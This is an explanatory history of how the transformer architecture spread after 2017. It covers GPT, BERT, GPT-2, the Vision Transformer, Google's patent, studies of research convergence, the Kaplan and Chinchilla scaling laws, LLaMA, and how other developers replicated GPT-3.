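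In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote that their model, GPT, "largely follows the original transformer work", and its specifications support this. GPT had 12 layers, where each of Google's two stacks had six, and used 768 numbers per token, where Google's standard model used 512. It had 12 attention heads rather than eight, so each head still used 64 numbers. The feed-forward network still expanded each token's list fourfold. Radford and colleagues let the model learn its own position numbers, which the Google team had found worked about as well as sine waves, and they replaced the max function with a smoother one. They kept Adam, layer normalisation and dropout.

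The largest change in OpenAI's GPT was to drop the transformer's encoder, which processes a source sentence. Ordinary text has no source sentence, only the words so far, so GPT was a stack of decoder layers without the step that had drawn on the encoder's output. Radford and colleagues credited this design to a 2018 conference paper by Peter Liu and others at Google, who had used it to generate Wikipedia articles. That team included Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, two of the transformer's eight creators.

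In pretraining, the software adjusted the parameters to maximise

L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. This is the same next-token objective as before, written as a sum of log probabilities to raise instead of a loss to lower. In fine-tuning, the software maximised L₂ + 0.5 × L₁, where L₂ is the log probability of the correct labels. OpenAI needed to add only one output layer for each task, because it turned every task into a single run of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the software joined the passage, the question and one possible answer, with a separator before the answer. It did this for each answer in turn and compared the resulting scores.

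A small laboratory could have trained GPT. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists the model at 117 million parameters. It was trained on 100 passes through over 7,000 unpublished books, which contained about a billion words according to *Adapting GPT, GPT-2 and BERT Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2021). Assuming one token per word, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives a training compute of about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly three times the estimate for Google's big translation model.

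GPT beat the previous best results on nine of 12 language tests. To find out how much the transformer had contributed, Radford and colleagues repeated the procedure with an LSTM, and the average score over eight tests fell from 74.7 to 69.1. When they kept the transformer but skipped the pretraining, the average fell to 59.9, so pretraining mattered more than architecture in this experiment. The 5.6-point gap between the transformer and the LSTM can't be converted into a compute multiplier, because the LSTM had only one layer and the researchers didn't match the two models for compute.

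In a smaller experiment that mattered for later work, Radford and colleagues tried the pretrained model on some tasks without any fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, for example, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Performance on such tests rose steadily during pretraining. This was early evidence that a transformer trained only to continue text could learn other skills.

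### BERT and GPT-2

In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the other half of the transformer, the encoder. GPT predicts each word from the words to its left, while the encoder lets every word draw on the words on both sides. Predicting the next word would be trivial for BERT because that word is already in the encoder's input, so the Google researchers hid some of the words and trained BERT to fill the gaps.

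Google published the transformer, OpenAI found a better use for it and published that, and Google then built on OpenAI's work with BERT. OpenAI's GPT had scored 72.8 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Four months later, BERT scored 80.5 and set new records on 11 tasks. Devlin and colleagues reported the GLUE score as an improvement of 7.7 points, which matches the gap between BERT and GPT. Their abstract also cites the GPT paper when contrasting BERT with recent models.

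OpenAI's GPT-2 followed in February 2019. *Transformer models* lists its changes to the architecture as "minor extensions". It could take in 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 512, and it applied layer normalisation before each step instead of after it:

GPT: LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

GPT-2: x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x))

In the second version, the input x travels up the stack without being normalised at every layer, which makes deep stacks easier to train. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also mentions better starting values for the parameters.

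GPT-2 differed from GPT mainly in size. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. It contained about ten times as many words as the books used to train GPT. OpenAI at first held back the largest version, but the design was public. By 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning* was describing decoder-only transformers as the standard architecture for large-scale language modelling.

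### Pictures and proteins

Text-based uses spread within months, while the best-known success in image recognition took more than three years. Vaswani and colleagues had planned from the start to try images, but the number of comparisons was a serious obstacle. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons per attention head in every layer.

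In October 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, among them Jakob Uszkoreit of the original transformer team, published the Vision Transformer. They cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a token, which gave 196 tokens and about 38,000 comparisons. They changed very little else in the encoder. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures, the model did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks. It overtook them only after training on a private Google collection of about 300 million. The transformer's advantage in this field therefore depended on a great deal of data, which few outside Google had.

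AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, used the transformer's attention mechanism but redesigned most of what surrounded it. The first AlphaFold, which competed in the field's prediction contest in 2018, used convolutional networks. DeepMind rebuilt the system around attention for the 2020 contest and published the details in July 2021. The input included a table of similar proteins from many species, and the network applied attention along its rows and down its columns. A second table, for pairs of positions in the protein, had its own specialised steps.

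Both of these steps and BERT came from Google or its parent company. Google's researchers could have learned about the transformer from an internal memo instead of a public paper. GPT and GPT-2 are better evidence of whether publication gave the idea to competitors.

### Shared code and departing authors

Tensor2Tensor, the software that Google released in 2017, was the code the team had used to train and evaluate its own models. A note in *Attention Is All You Need* credits Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with long days of work on this library, which replaced the team's first version and greatly improved the results. Evidently the transformer worked partly because of details in the code, and anyone who downloaded the library got those details too.

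OpenAI also released code with GPT. In November 2018, a few weeks after BERT appeared, the company Hugging Face published a version of BERT for PyTorch, Facebook's popular programming framework. During 2019, Hugging Face expanded this into a library, Transformers, which offered many models through the same few commands. In *Transformer models*, the links for GPT and GPT-2 lead to the library's documentation rather than to OpenAI.

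Such libraries supplied trained parameters as well as programs, so a newcomer could skip pretraining. *Adapting GPT, GPT-2 and BERT Language Models for Speech Recognition*, for example, applied the published models of two competing companies to a field that neither had designed them for.

All eight people who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google. Illia Polosukhin left in 2017 and co-founded a startup, later known as NEAR. Gomez, who had worked on the transformer as an intern from the University of Toronto, co-founded Cohere in 2019. In 2021 Kaiser joined OpenAI, Shazeer co-founded Character.AI, and Uszkoreit co-founded the biotechnology company Inceptive. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar left the same year to start Adept with others. Llion Jones, the last to leave, co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024.

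Most of these departures came after the transformer had already spread beyond Google, though they are sometimes described as how Google lost it. When OpenAI announced GPT, only Polosukhin and Gomez had left, neither of them for OpenAI, and none of the eight is an author of the GPT paper. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote that paper, had worked at Google but left in 2015, well before the transformer existed. People who left later took valuable experience with them, some of it surely with unpublished work, but by then anyone could in practice use the basic design.

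### The patent

Google published the transformer openly but also patented it. The company first filed for a US patent in May 2017, a few weeks before the preprint, and named all eight authors as inventors. The patent office granted the patent in October 2019.

GPT, BERT and GPT-2 were all out by the time Google's transformer patent was granted, and a patent owner can generally sue only after the grant. Google had released Tensor2Tensor under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users permission under any patents that the contributed code itself would infringe. That permission doesn't extend to a competitor who writes a transformer from scratch, so Google might in principle have demanded payment from OpenAI and many others.

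Google apparently didn't sue anyone over its transformer patent, and its reasons can only be inferred. Infringement is hard to prove when the method runs inside someone else's data centre, and a large competitor could have countersued over its own patents. Google was also benefiting from improvements that others published, as BERT shows, and lawsuits would have put those at risk.

The episode has since become a warning to other companies. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), covers a study that found most of the highest-valued AI startups had never taken a leading part in a research paper, and quotes AI researchers who were not surprised. Mohamed Abdalla, who studies AI ethics at the University of Alberta, called the transformer paper a classic cautionary tale. He said Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it. Companies often keep patent licences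 confidential, so outsiders can't be certain that nobody pays, but his claim fits how quickly firms of every size adopted the design.

Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas gave a more general reason. According to 许, he contrasted AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent. An AI company that discloses a technical advance tends to get little in return. A drug patent usually covers a particular molecule, which a competitor can't alter much without losing the effect, whereas OpenAI dropped half of the transformer and got a more useful model.

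### How completely the field converged

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) give a much broader measure of the transformer's spread than its adoption by a few famous projects. They analysed about 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and tracked the topics of 3.7 million authors.

Researchers picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each paper's abstract. They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread over the keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. It stayed close to 0.26 through the rise of the web, the smartphone and even the deep-learning boom after 2012, then rose from 2017, reaching 0.33 by 2025. Over those eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew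 from 40 percent to over 55 percent.

Lu and colleagues also assigned each author to AI, systems or theory for every year, according to where most of that author's papers fell, and counted the changes between fields. Of 918,862 changes, 53.8 percent ended in AI. Moves out of AI ended in one of the other two fields, so they made up at most 46.2 percent of the total, and moves into AI outnumbered them by at least about 70,000.

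This is not specific evidence of the transformer's spread, however, because the 53.8 percent covers the full 36 years, and AI gained more people than it lost in every one of them. The study also defines "AI" broadly, including recommender systems, fuzzy logic and QR codes, so a move into AI is not necessarily a move to transformers.

The keyword measure is better evidence, because it changes direction at about the right time. But the published curve is a three-year rolling average, which blurs the date of any turn, and few papers published in 2017 could have reflected an idea posted in June of that year. The transformer probably contributed a good deal to the concentration after 2018, when GPT and BERT showed that one architecture could handle many tasks, but this study can't separate its effect from those of other events around the same time. Google released its TensorFlow framework in late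 2015, PyTorch came out in early 2017, and in July 2017 the Chinese government announced a national plan to lead the world in AI.

### Does convergence use up ideas?

Lu and colleagues go further and argue that such convergence is harmful. In their view, breakthroughs recombine existing ideas, as the transformer did, but a successful breakthrough also draws researchers away from the alternatives. The more successful it is, the fewer unfamiliar ideas remain in circulation for the next breakthrough to use.

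To test this, they treated every noun in titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea counted as new when it first appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and as out of use after three years below that level. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, and declined each time. The number of ideas in use followed an S-shaped curve, then fell modestly below it after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer. The same rise and fall appeared in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging frozen molecules, and again after AlphaFold. Cryo-electron microscopy came mainly from academic laboratories, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on corporate control of research.

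The claim of ever steeper exhaustion is based on too little data. The fitted curve has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 provides only about six yearly observations, so the curve could pass close to almost any set of points. The rise and fall is easier to believe, but it has a less worrying explanation. A breakthrough makes many easy projects possible, and the rate of novelty returns to normal once researchers finish them. This doesn't necessarily make the next breakthrough harder.

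Lu and colleagues count large language models as the third major breakthrough, after AlexNet and the transformer, but this case is awkward for their study. The breakthrough came from scaling up the dominant architecture while the field was converging, with little need for neglected alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion about what follows it.

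Convergence may also be efficient. When nearly everyone uses the same architecture, an improvement found by one group works in everyone else's models, and chip designers and library authors have only one architecture to optimise for. A 1.2x compute multiplier is more useful to the world if a thousand developers can use it than if each has a different kind of network. Lu and colleagues reply that a field can exploit its current approach and still keep enough variety for the next one, and that whether it does so depends on its institutions. This is reasonable advice, but following it requires knowing how much variety is enough, and they concede that nobody can yet tell which ideas will matter next. There is good evidence that attention has narrowed, but the claim that this does damage is still a hypothesis.

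### What publication contributed

The transformer almost certainly reached OpenAI through published papers. When Radford and colleagues developed GPT, they cited the 2017 paper, copied most of its specifications and took their main modification from a second Google paper. No member of the original transformer team was involved. Someone may have given them advice in private, but nothing in GPT's design required it.

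The released code probably mattered more to others than to OpenAI, whose staff could build a transformer from the description. A working program saved university groups and small companies weeks of effort and many possible mistakes. Hugging Face's library then made it possible to try a transformer with almost no effort. Easy access to code helps explain how widely the idea spread, but is less useful for explaining why the first competitor adopted it.

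The transformer could spread this way because it ran well on GPUs that laboratories already owned. If it had needed a chip that only Google had, publication would have achieved much less. Something like that happened with the Vision Transformer, whose main experiment used a private image collection, so outsiders could read the paper but couldn't repeat the experiment.

It is harder to say what would have happened if Google had not published the transformer, but its ingredients were already widely known. *Attention Is All You Need* cites earlier uses of self-attention for reading comprehension, summarising articles and representing sentences, by groups at the University of Edinburgh, Salesforce and the University of Montreal among others. DeepMind and Facebook had already built translation systems that replaced recurrence with convolution so that chips could process all the words at once.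 Facebook's had appeared only a month before Google's paper. Another group would have needed only to combine the two lines of work and discover that attention was enough without convolution.

That last step may have been less obvious than it looks now. Details such as the number of heads and the use of dropout clearly affected the scores, and the Google team's results improved greatly after it rewrote its software. A competitor with a partly tuned version might have seen mediocre scores and abandoned the design.

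In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) examined how often AI researchers make the same discovery at the same time, using 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading AI conference. The method represents each paper by a list of numbers derived from the later papers that built on it, directly or indirectly. Two papers from the same year are a candidate for simultaneous discovery if they share no authors and their lists are nearly identical.

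This produced 483,809 candidate pairs, most of them false matches between papers with hardly any citations. In 162 pairs, both papers had a recognisable topic and at least three citations from other ICLR papers, but only four of those pairs were on the same topic. Huang concluded that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, where an earlier study had used a similar method. The suggested explanation is that preprints circulate so quickly that the second group reads about the idea before finishing its own work, then cites the first group and builds on its result instead of making the discovery independently.

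If that explanation is right, simultaneous discoveries in AI may be rare because publication interrupts other researchers who would have reached the same idea. Huang offers two alternatives. Topics in AI change so quickly that one of two similar papers may come to be seen as the follow-up to the other, and papers that look alike may just be written for the same benchmark. The method is also unreliable at identifying simultaneous discoveries. The one same-topic pair that passed the further checks consists of a paper on how robots judge whether objects fit together and a benchmark for safe robot hands, which do not appear to be the same discovery. The data include only citations between ICLR papers, and the transformer paper appeared at a different conference. So the study offers a plausible mechanism but no direct evidence about the transformer.

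Google would have found it hard to keep the transformer secret even without publishing a paper. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing, which for the transformer meant November 2018, so Google would also have had to give up the patent. Polosukhin and Gomez had already left the company knowing fully how the design worked.

A delay of one or two years therefore seems more likely than a lasting monopoly, although no experiment can confirm this. The delay would also have affected Google. Without the 2017 paper, there would have been no GPT in June 2018, and Google's researchers would have had to develop BERT without GPT as an example.

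## Scaling laws, Chinchilla and the copies of GPT-3, 2020 to 2023

By the start of 2020 anyone could build a transformer, but developers had little evidence of whether spending ten times as much on the next one would be worthwhile. GPT-2 had improved on the smaller GPT, but two models were too few to establish a trend. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas relating a model's loss to its size, the amount of its training text and the compute used to train it. Four months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2.

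The formulas were about how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. A better division acts as a compute multiplier, just as a better architecture does, without changing the transformer.

### What OpenAI measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. With plenty of text, the loss depended on the number of parameters N. With a large model and limited text, it depended on the number of tokens D:

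L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the text lowers it by about 6 percent. The model's proportions hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of its width to its number of layers 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent. A planner could therefore concentrate on N and D.

Their law for compute assumes the best division between the two, which they found to be

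N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about five times larger but use only about twice as much text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the first two formulas, in which extra text helps slightly more than extra parameters. But those formulas describe models trained until they nearly stop improving, which wastes compute. In the experiments, a larger model needed fewer tokens than a smaller one to reach the same loss. It was therefore more efficient to train a large model and stop early, at a loss about 10 percent above the level it would eventually have reached.

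Kaplan and colleagues compared stopping early with the usual practice of training to within about 2 percent of that level. Stopping early reached the same loss with 65 percent less compute, a compute multiplier of nearly 3, but required a model 2.7 times larger.

### What the forecast was worth

The formulas were also useful for forecasting. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $33 million. A company is more willing to spend that much if it can first estimate the result from cheap experiments on small models.

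The forecast covered only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and they had no theory to explain why the formulas held. GPT-3 showed that lowering the loss could produce useful abilities, since it could attempt new tasks from written instructions or a few examples, without fine-tuning. Competitors learned from the two papers that a bigger budget would reliably lower the loss and that doing so was worthwhile.

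The formulas also conflicted when extended far enough. At around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute law predicted a lower loss than was possible under the text law, because the recommended amount of text grew so slowly. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must fail at or before that point, though they thought their estimate of it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. By December 2020 DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, well inside the uncertain range.

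### DeepMind's three methods

Most developers of very large models had kept the amount of text roughly constant while adding parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 had 178 billion and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia was trained on only 270 billion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether DeepMind could have made better use of the computing power that trained Gopher. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide computing power between more parameters and more text.

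In their first method, they trained each model size four times, over training lengths that differed by up to 16-fold, and plotted the loss against the compute used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had been trained on.

The second method fixed the compute instead. For each of nine amounts of compute between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the researchers trained models of many sizes, adjusting the length of the training text so that every run used the same amount of compute. Small models did badly because they had too few parameters, and large ones because they had too little text. To estimate the best size, the researchers fitted a parabola to the models' losses and found its minimum.

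For the third method they fitted one formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unavoidable loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best division follows from the constraint C = 6ND. Making the model 1 percent larger then means using about 1 percent less text. At the optimum this swap changes nothing, so the gain from size equals the loss from text:

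αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Substituting D = C / 6N and solving for N gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), an exponent of about 0.45.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three methods implied that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should roughly triple both. The results were similar for other training data. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power of 0.50 for a public collection of web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

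### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's budget, the three methods recommended a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion, trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. The rule of thumb for compute shows how similar the two budgets were:

Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

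Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. By this rule it used 17 percent more compute, but the rule is approximate, and a more detailed count puts Gopher at 6.3 × 10²³. The fitted formula shows where the improvement should come from:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
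| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Predicted total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was so large that extra parameters could hardly help it, and its shortage of training text added five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowered it by 0.09.

Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with Gopher's 54.4. It also needed only about a quarter of the computing power to run.

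This wasn't a perfectly controlled test, because Chinchilla also had a better version of the Adam optimiser, a slightly different tokeniser and more precise storage of its parameters during training. Its larger training set was also more likely to contain some test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of plain text prediction. They had only two comparable runs at this scale, but luck is an unlikely explanation because they had used the three methods to predict the result before training Chinchilla.

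The same formula gives a rough compute multiplier. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens should reach the same loss with about a third of the compute. Cottier also estimated a gain of roughly 3x.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen much, and their loss was higher than it needed to be.

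In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first imitated the 2020 set-up and got model-size exponents of 0.84 to 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73 to allow for inefficient batch sizes. Then they corrected one feature of the set-up at a time.

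Kaplan and colleagues had left the embeddings out of the parameter count, along with the final layer that turns the model's output into probabilities for each token. Leaving out the final layer understated the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it did. Counting that layer lowered the exponent to 0.70.

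The next problem was the warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. In 2020 it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A small model with a small compute budget should have finished training by then, but it needed extra text to get past the warmup. This led to an overestimate of how much text was best for small budgets, so the best amount seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased. Making the warmup proportional to model size brought the exponent down to 0.60.

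Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as DeepMind's explanation required, moved the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size (the amount of text per adjustment) together with the learning rate and one of the optimiser's settings closed the gap. The exponents were then 0.50 and 0.52 on two collections of text, even though the learning rate was never lowered during training. These results confirmed DeepMind's rule, but they also showed that its explanation of OpenAI's error was mostly wrong.

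*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses simulation to reach a simpler explanation. It assumes DeepMind's formula is true, applies it to models as small as OpenAI's, leaves out the embedding parameters, and gets an exponent close to 0.73. So small models and an incomplete parameter count were enough to produce the published figure, although Porian and colleagues' experiments show that the training settings mattered too.

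Because the two rules have different exponents, the amount of compute wasted by following the wrong one depends on scale. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule recommended 4.7 billion parameters and DeepMind's 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of about each size, and the smaller one performed better. Extended to Gopher's compute budget, the rules give about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters, a sevenfold difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that switching rules improved efficiency very little at small scales, but by 3.7x in its reconstruction of progress up to 2023. This estimate assumes that developers had been following the 2020 rule, which is uncertain, since Gopher, for example, was much smaller than that rule recommended.

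### Corrections to Chinchilla

The 2022 paper also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from its graphs and found that the published formula fit the data poorly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the printed constants had lost accuracy in rounding. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had probably done fewer than 500. The breakdown of Gopher's and Chinchilla's losses above uses the printed constants, so it is approximate.

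The correction strengthened the main conclusion, because the repaired third method agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies another flaw in the Chinchilla paper, whose description of its models allows three different parameter counts, up to 15.2 percent apart. The recommended ratio of text to parameters is about the same whichever count is used.

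Researchers are still improving the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines DeepMind's exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues linked model size and the amount of training text. On one large set of training runs, this roughly halved the prediction error within the tested range, but it barely improved the most distant predictions.

### LLaMA and the case for smaller models

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Anyone with enough text could apply it without new code. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) describes a family of open models that followed it, and confirms that 20 was close to the best ratio on the Pile, a public text collection.

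The most influential adopter was Meta. In February 2023, 11 months after the Chinchilla paper, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, presented four models and described their approach as inspired by DeepMind's scaling laws. Only the largest stayed near the recommended ratio:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
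| 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

The largest LLaMA nearly matched Chinchilla in size, amount of training text and compute. It did slightly better on most tests of common sense but a few points worse on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues thought the lower MMLU score might be because they had trained it on far fewer books.

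Meta trained its smaller models for longer than DeepMind's rule called for because the rule minimises only the cost of training. A company that serves a model to the public also pays every time someone uses it, and a small model is cheaper to run. Under DeepMind's rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would be trained on 200 billion tokens, but Meta's smallest model was still improving after a trillion.

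A model smaller than the training optimum can use less compute overall if it processes enough tokens after training. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of what training takes. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a model 40 percent smaller than the optimum could reach the same loss with 20 percent more training compute. If the optimal run takes 6ND FLOP, where D is the number of training tokens, the smaller model takes an extra 1.2ND to train and then saves 0.8N on every token it processes, so it makes up the difference after roughly 1.5D tokens. For a model with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, that is 2.1 trillion. Ten million users who each exchanged 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in seven months.

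This calculation relies on the 2020 estimates, but large departures from the best ratio also raised the loss only slightly in the *Cerebras-GPT* experiments. According to *Cabrita* (2023), a paper on adapting LLaMA to Portuguese, several other developers soon trained small models on unusually large amounts of text.

LLaMA also shows how much a competitor could gain from published ideas. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of the compute. Some of that efficiency came from better use of text and some from other people's improvements to the transformer. Touvron and colleagues took the position of layer normalisation from GPT-3, a feed-forward function from Google's PaLM, and a method of representing word order from a model by the volunteer research group EleutherAI. They trained only on publicly available text. But they also had 2,048 Nvidia A100 GPUs,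 on which the largest model took about three weeks to train.

### How many developers copied GPT-3

Cottier's 2022 study looked at how GPT-3-like models spread before LLaMA. The study's database defines these as dense language models (ones that use all their parameters for every token) trained with at least about as much compute as GPT-3. The study itself used a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total.

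By September 2022 there were 13 such models, counting GPT-3. Nine came from research projects that built on GPT-3 without trying to reproduce it exactly. Their developers included Google and DeepMind, Microsoft with Nvidia, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Inspur and Baidu in China. None of the nine had widely available weights. The other three were Meta's OPT-175B, which researchers could request; BLOOM, from the international collaboration BigScience; and GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

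The delay depended on what counted as catching up. Cottier judged that DeepMind had a better model within seven months of GPT-3's publication, when it finished training Gopher, though it kept Gopher private for another year. The first successful replication of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, after 23 months, but a true replica may have taken longer. OPT-175B scored about 2 percent lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, just within Cottier's limit for a replica, and in January 2023 he added a note accepting that it was very likely significantly less capable overall.

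Compute was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier estimated that it cost about 16 times as much as the staff, though the ratio could have been anywhere from 3 to 81. He was 85 percent confident that no university, small company or independent group had publicly built a GPT-3-like model on its own. But compute was getting cheaper. OPT-175B's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's cost, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips did more computation per dollar.

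Engineering skill came next. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities helped most, followed by free compute from sponsors and open-source training software. French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million for compute, and the cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free to test them.

These findings are based on about 500 hours of research and exchanges with some 30 experts. Many of the numbers are educated guesses with a tenfold range. The ranking of obstacles is more reliable than any single figure, because it fits the fact that nearly every successful copy came from a well-funded company.

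### Knowing, having the recipe and carrying it out

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, text and engineers for a model like GPT-3. In Cottier's judgement, they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. The results were therefore the most valuable part of OpenAI's papers for them.

That knowledge probably saved them months. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's study, gives a best guess that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of the paper from that of inside information or the excitement after people began using GPT-3. DeepMind had started building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push."

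Less wealthy developers had more use for the recipe, meaning the architecture, the settings and the training procedure. OpenAI published most of this for GPT-3 but declined to do the same for GPT-4 three years later. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings instead of searching for its own, which Cottier estimated saved about a month. He also estimated that publishing all such settings generally saves a copier 8 percent of the compute needed for a replica, because it can skip some experiments. This is small compared with the roughly threefold saving from Chinchilla's rule.

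EleutherAI had the recipe but not enough compute to train anything larger than a 20-billion-parameter model, which performed well below GPT-3. A team also needed tacit knowledge, such as how to keep thousands of chips busy and find the fault when a long training run went wrong. Cottier thought a project needed people with at least two years' combined experience of training models with billions of parameters.

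Money could replace some of this skill, since a rich team can afford failed runs. Cottier estimated that four people with that much experience could replicate GPT-3 with about $10 million for compute. A developer with $2 million would need expertise and hardware that only the top three to seven companies had.

Software gradually made some of the skill public. OpenAI did not release the programs it had used to train GPT-3, so others had to work out how to divide such a large model among many chips. Nvidia researchers published a solution in 2021 along with their code, Megatron-LM. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience used it, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. Sid Black of EleutherAI found it frustrating to adapt but "really fast". Cottier estimated that the earlier lack of such code had delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks, because Meta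 had more engineers to write its own.

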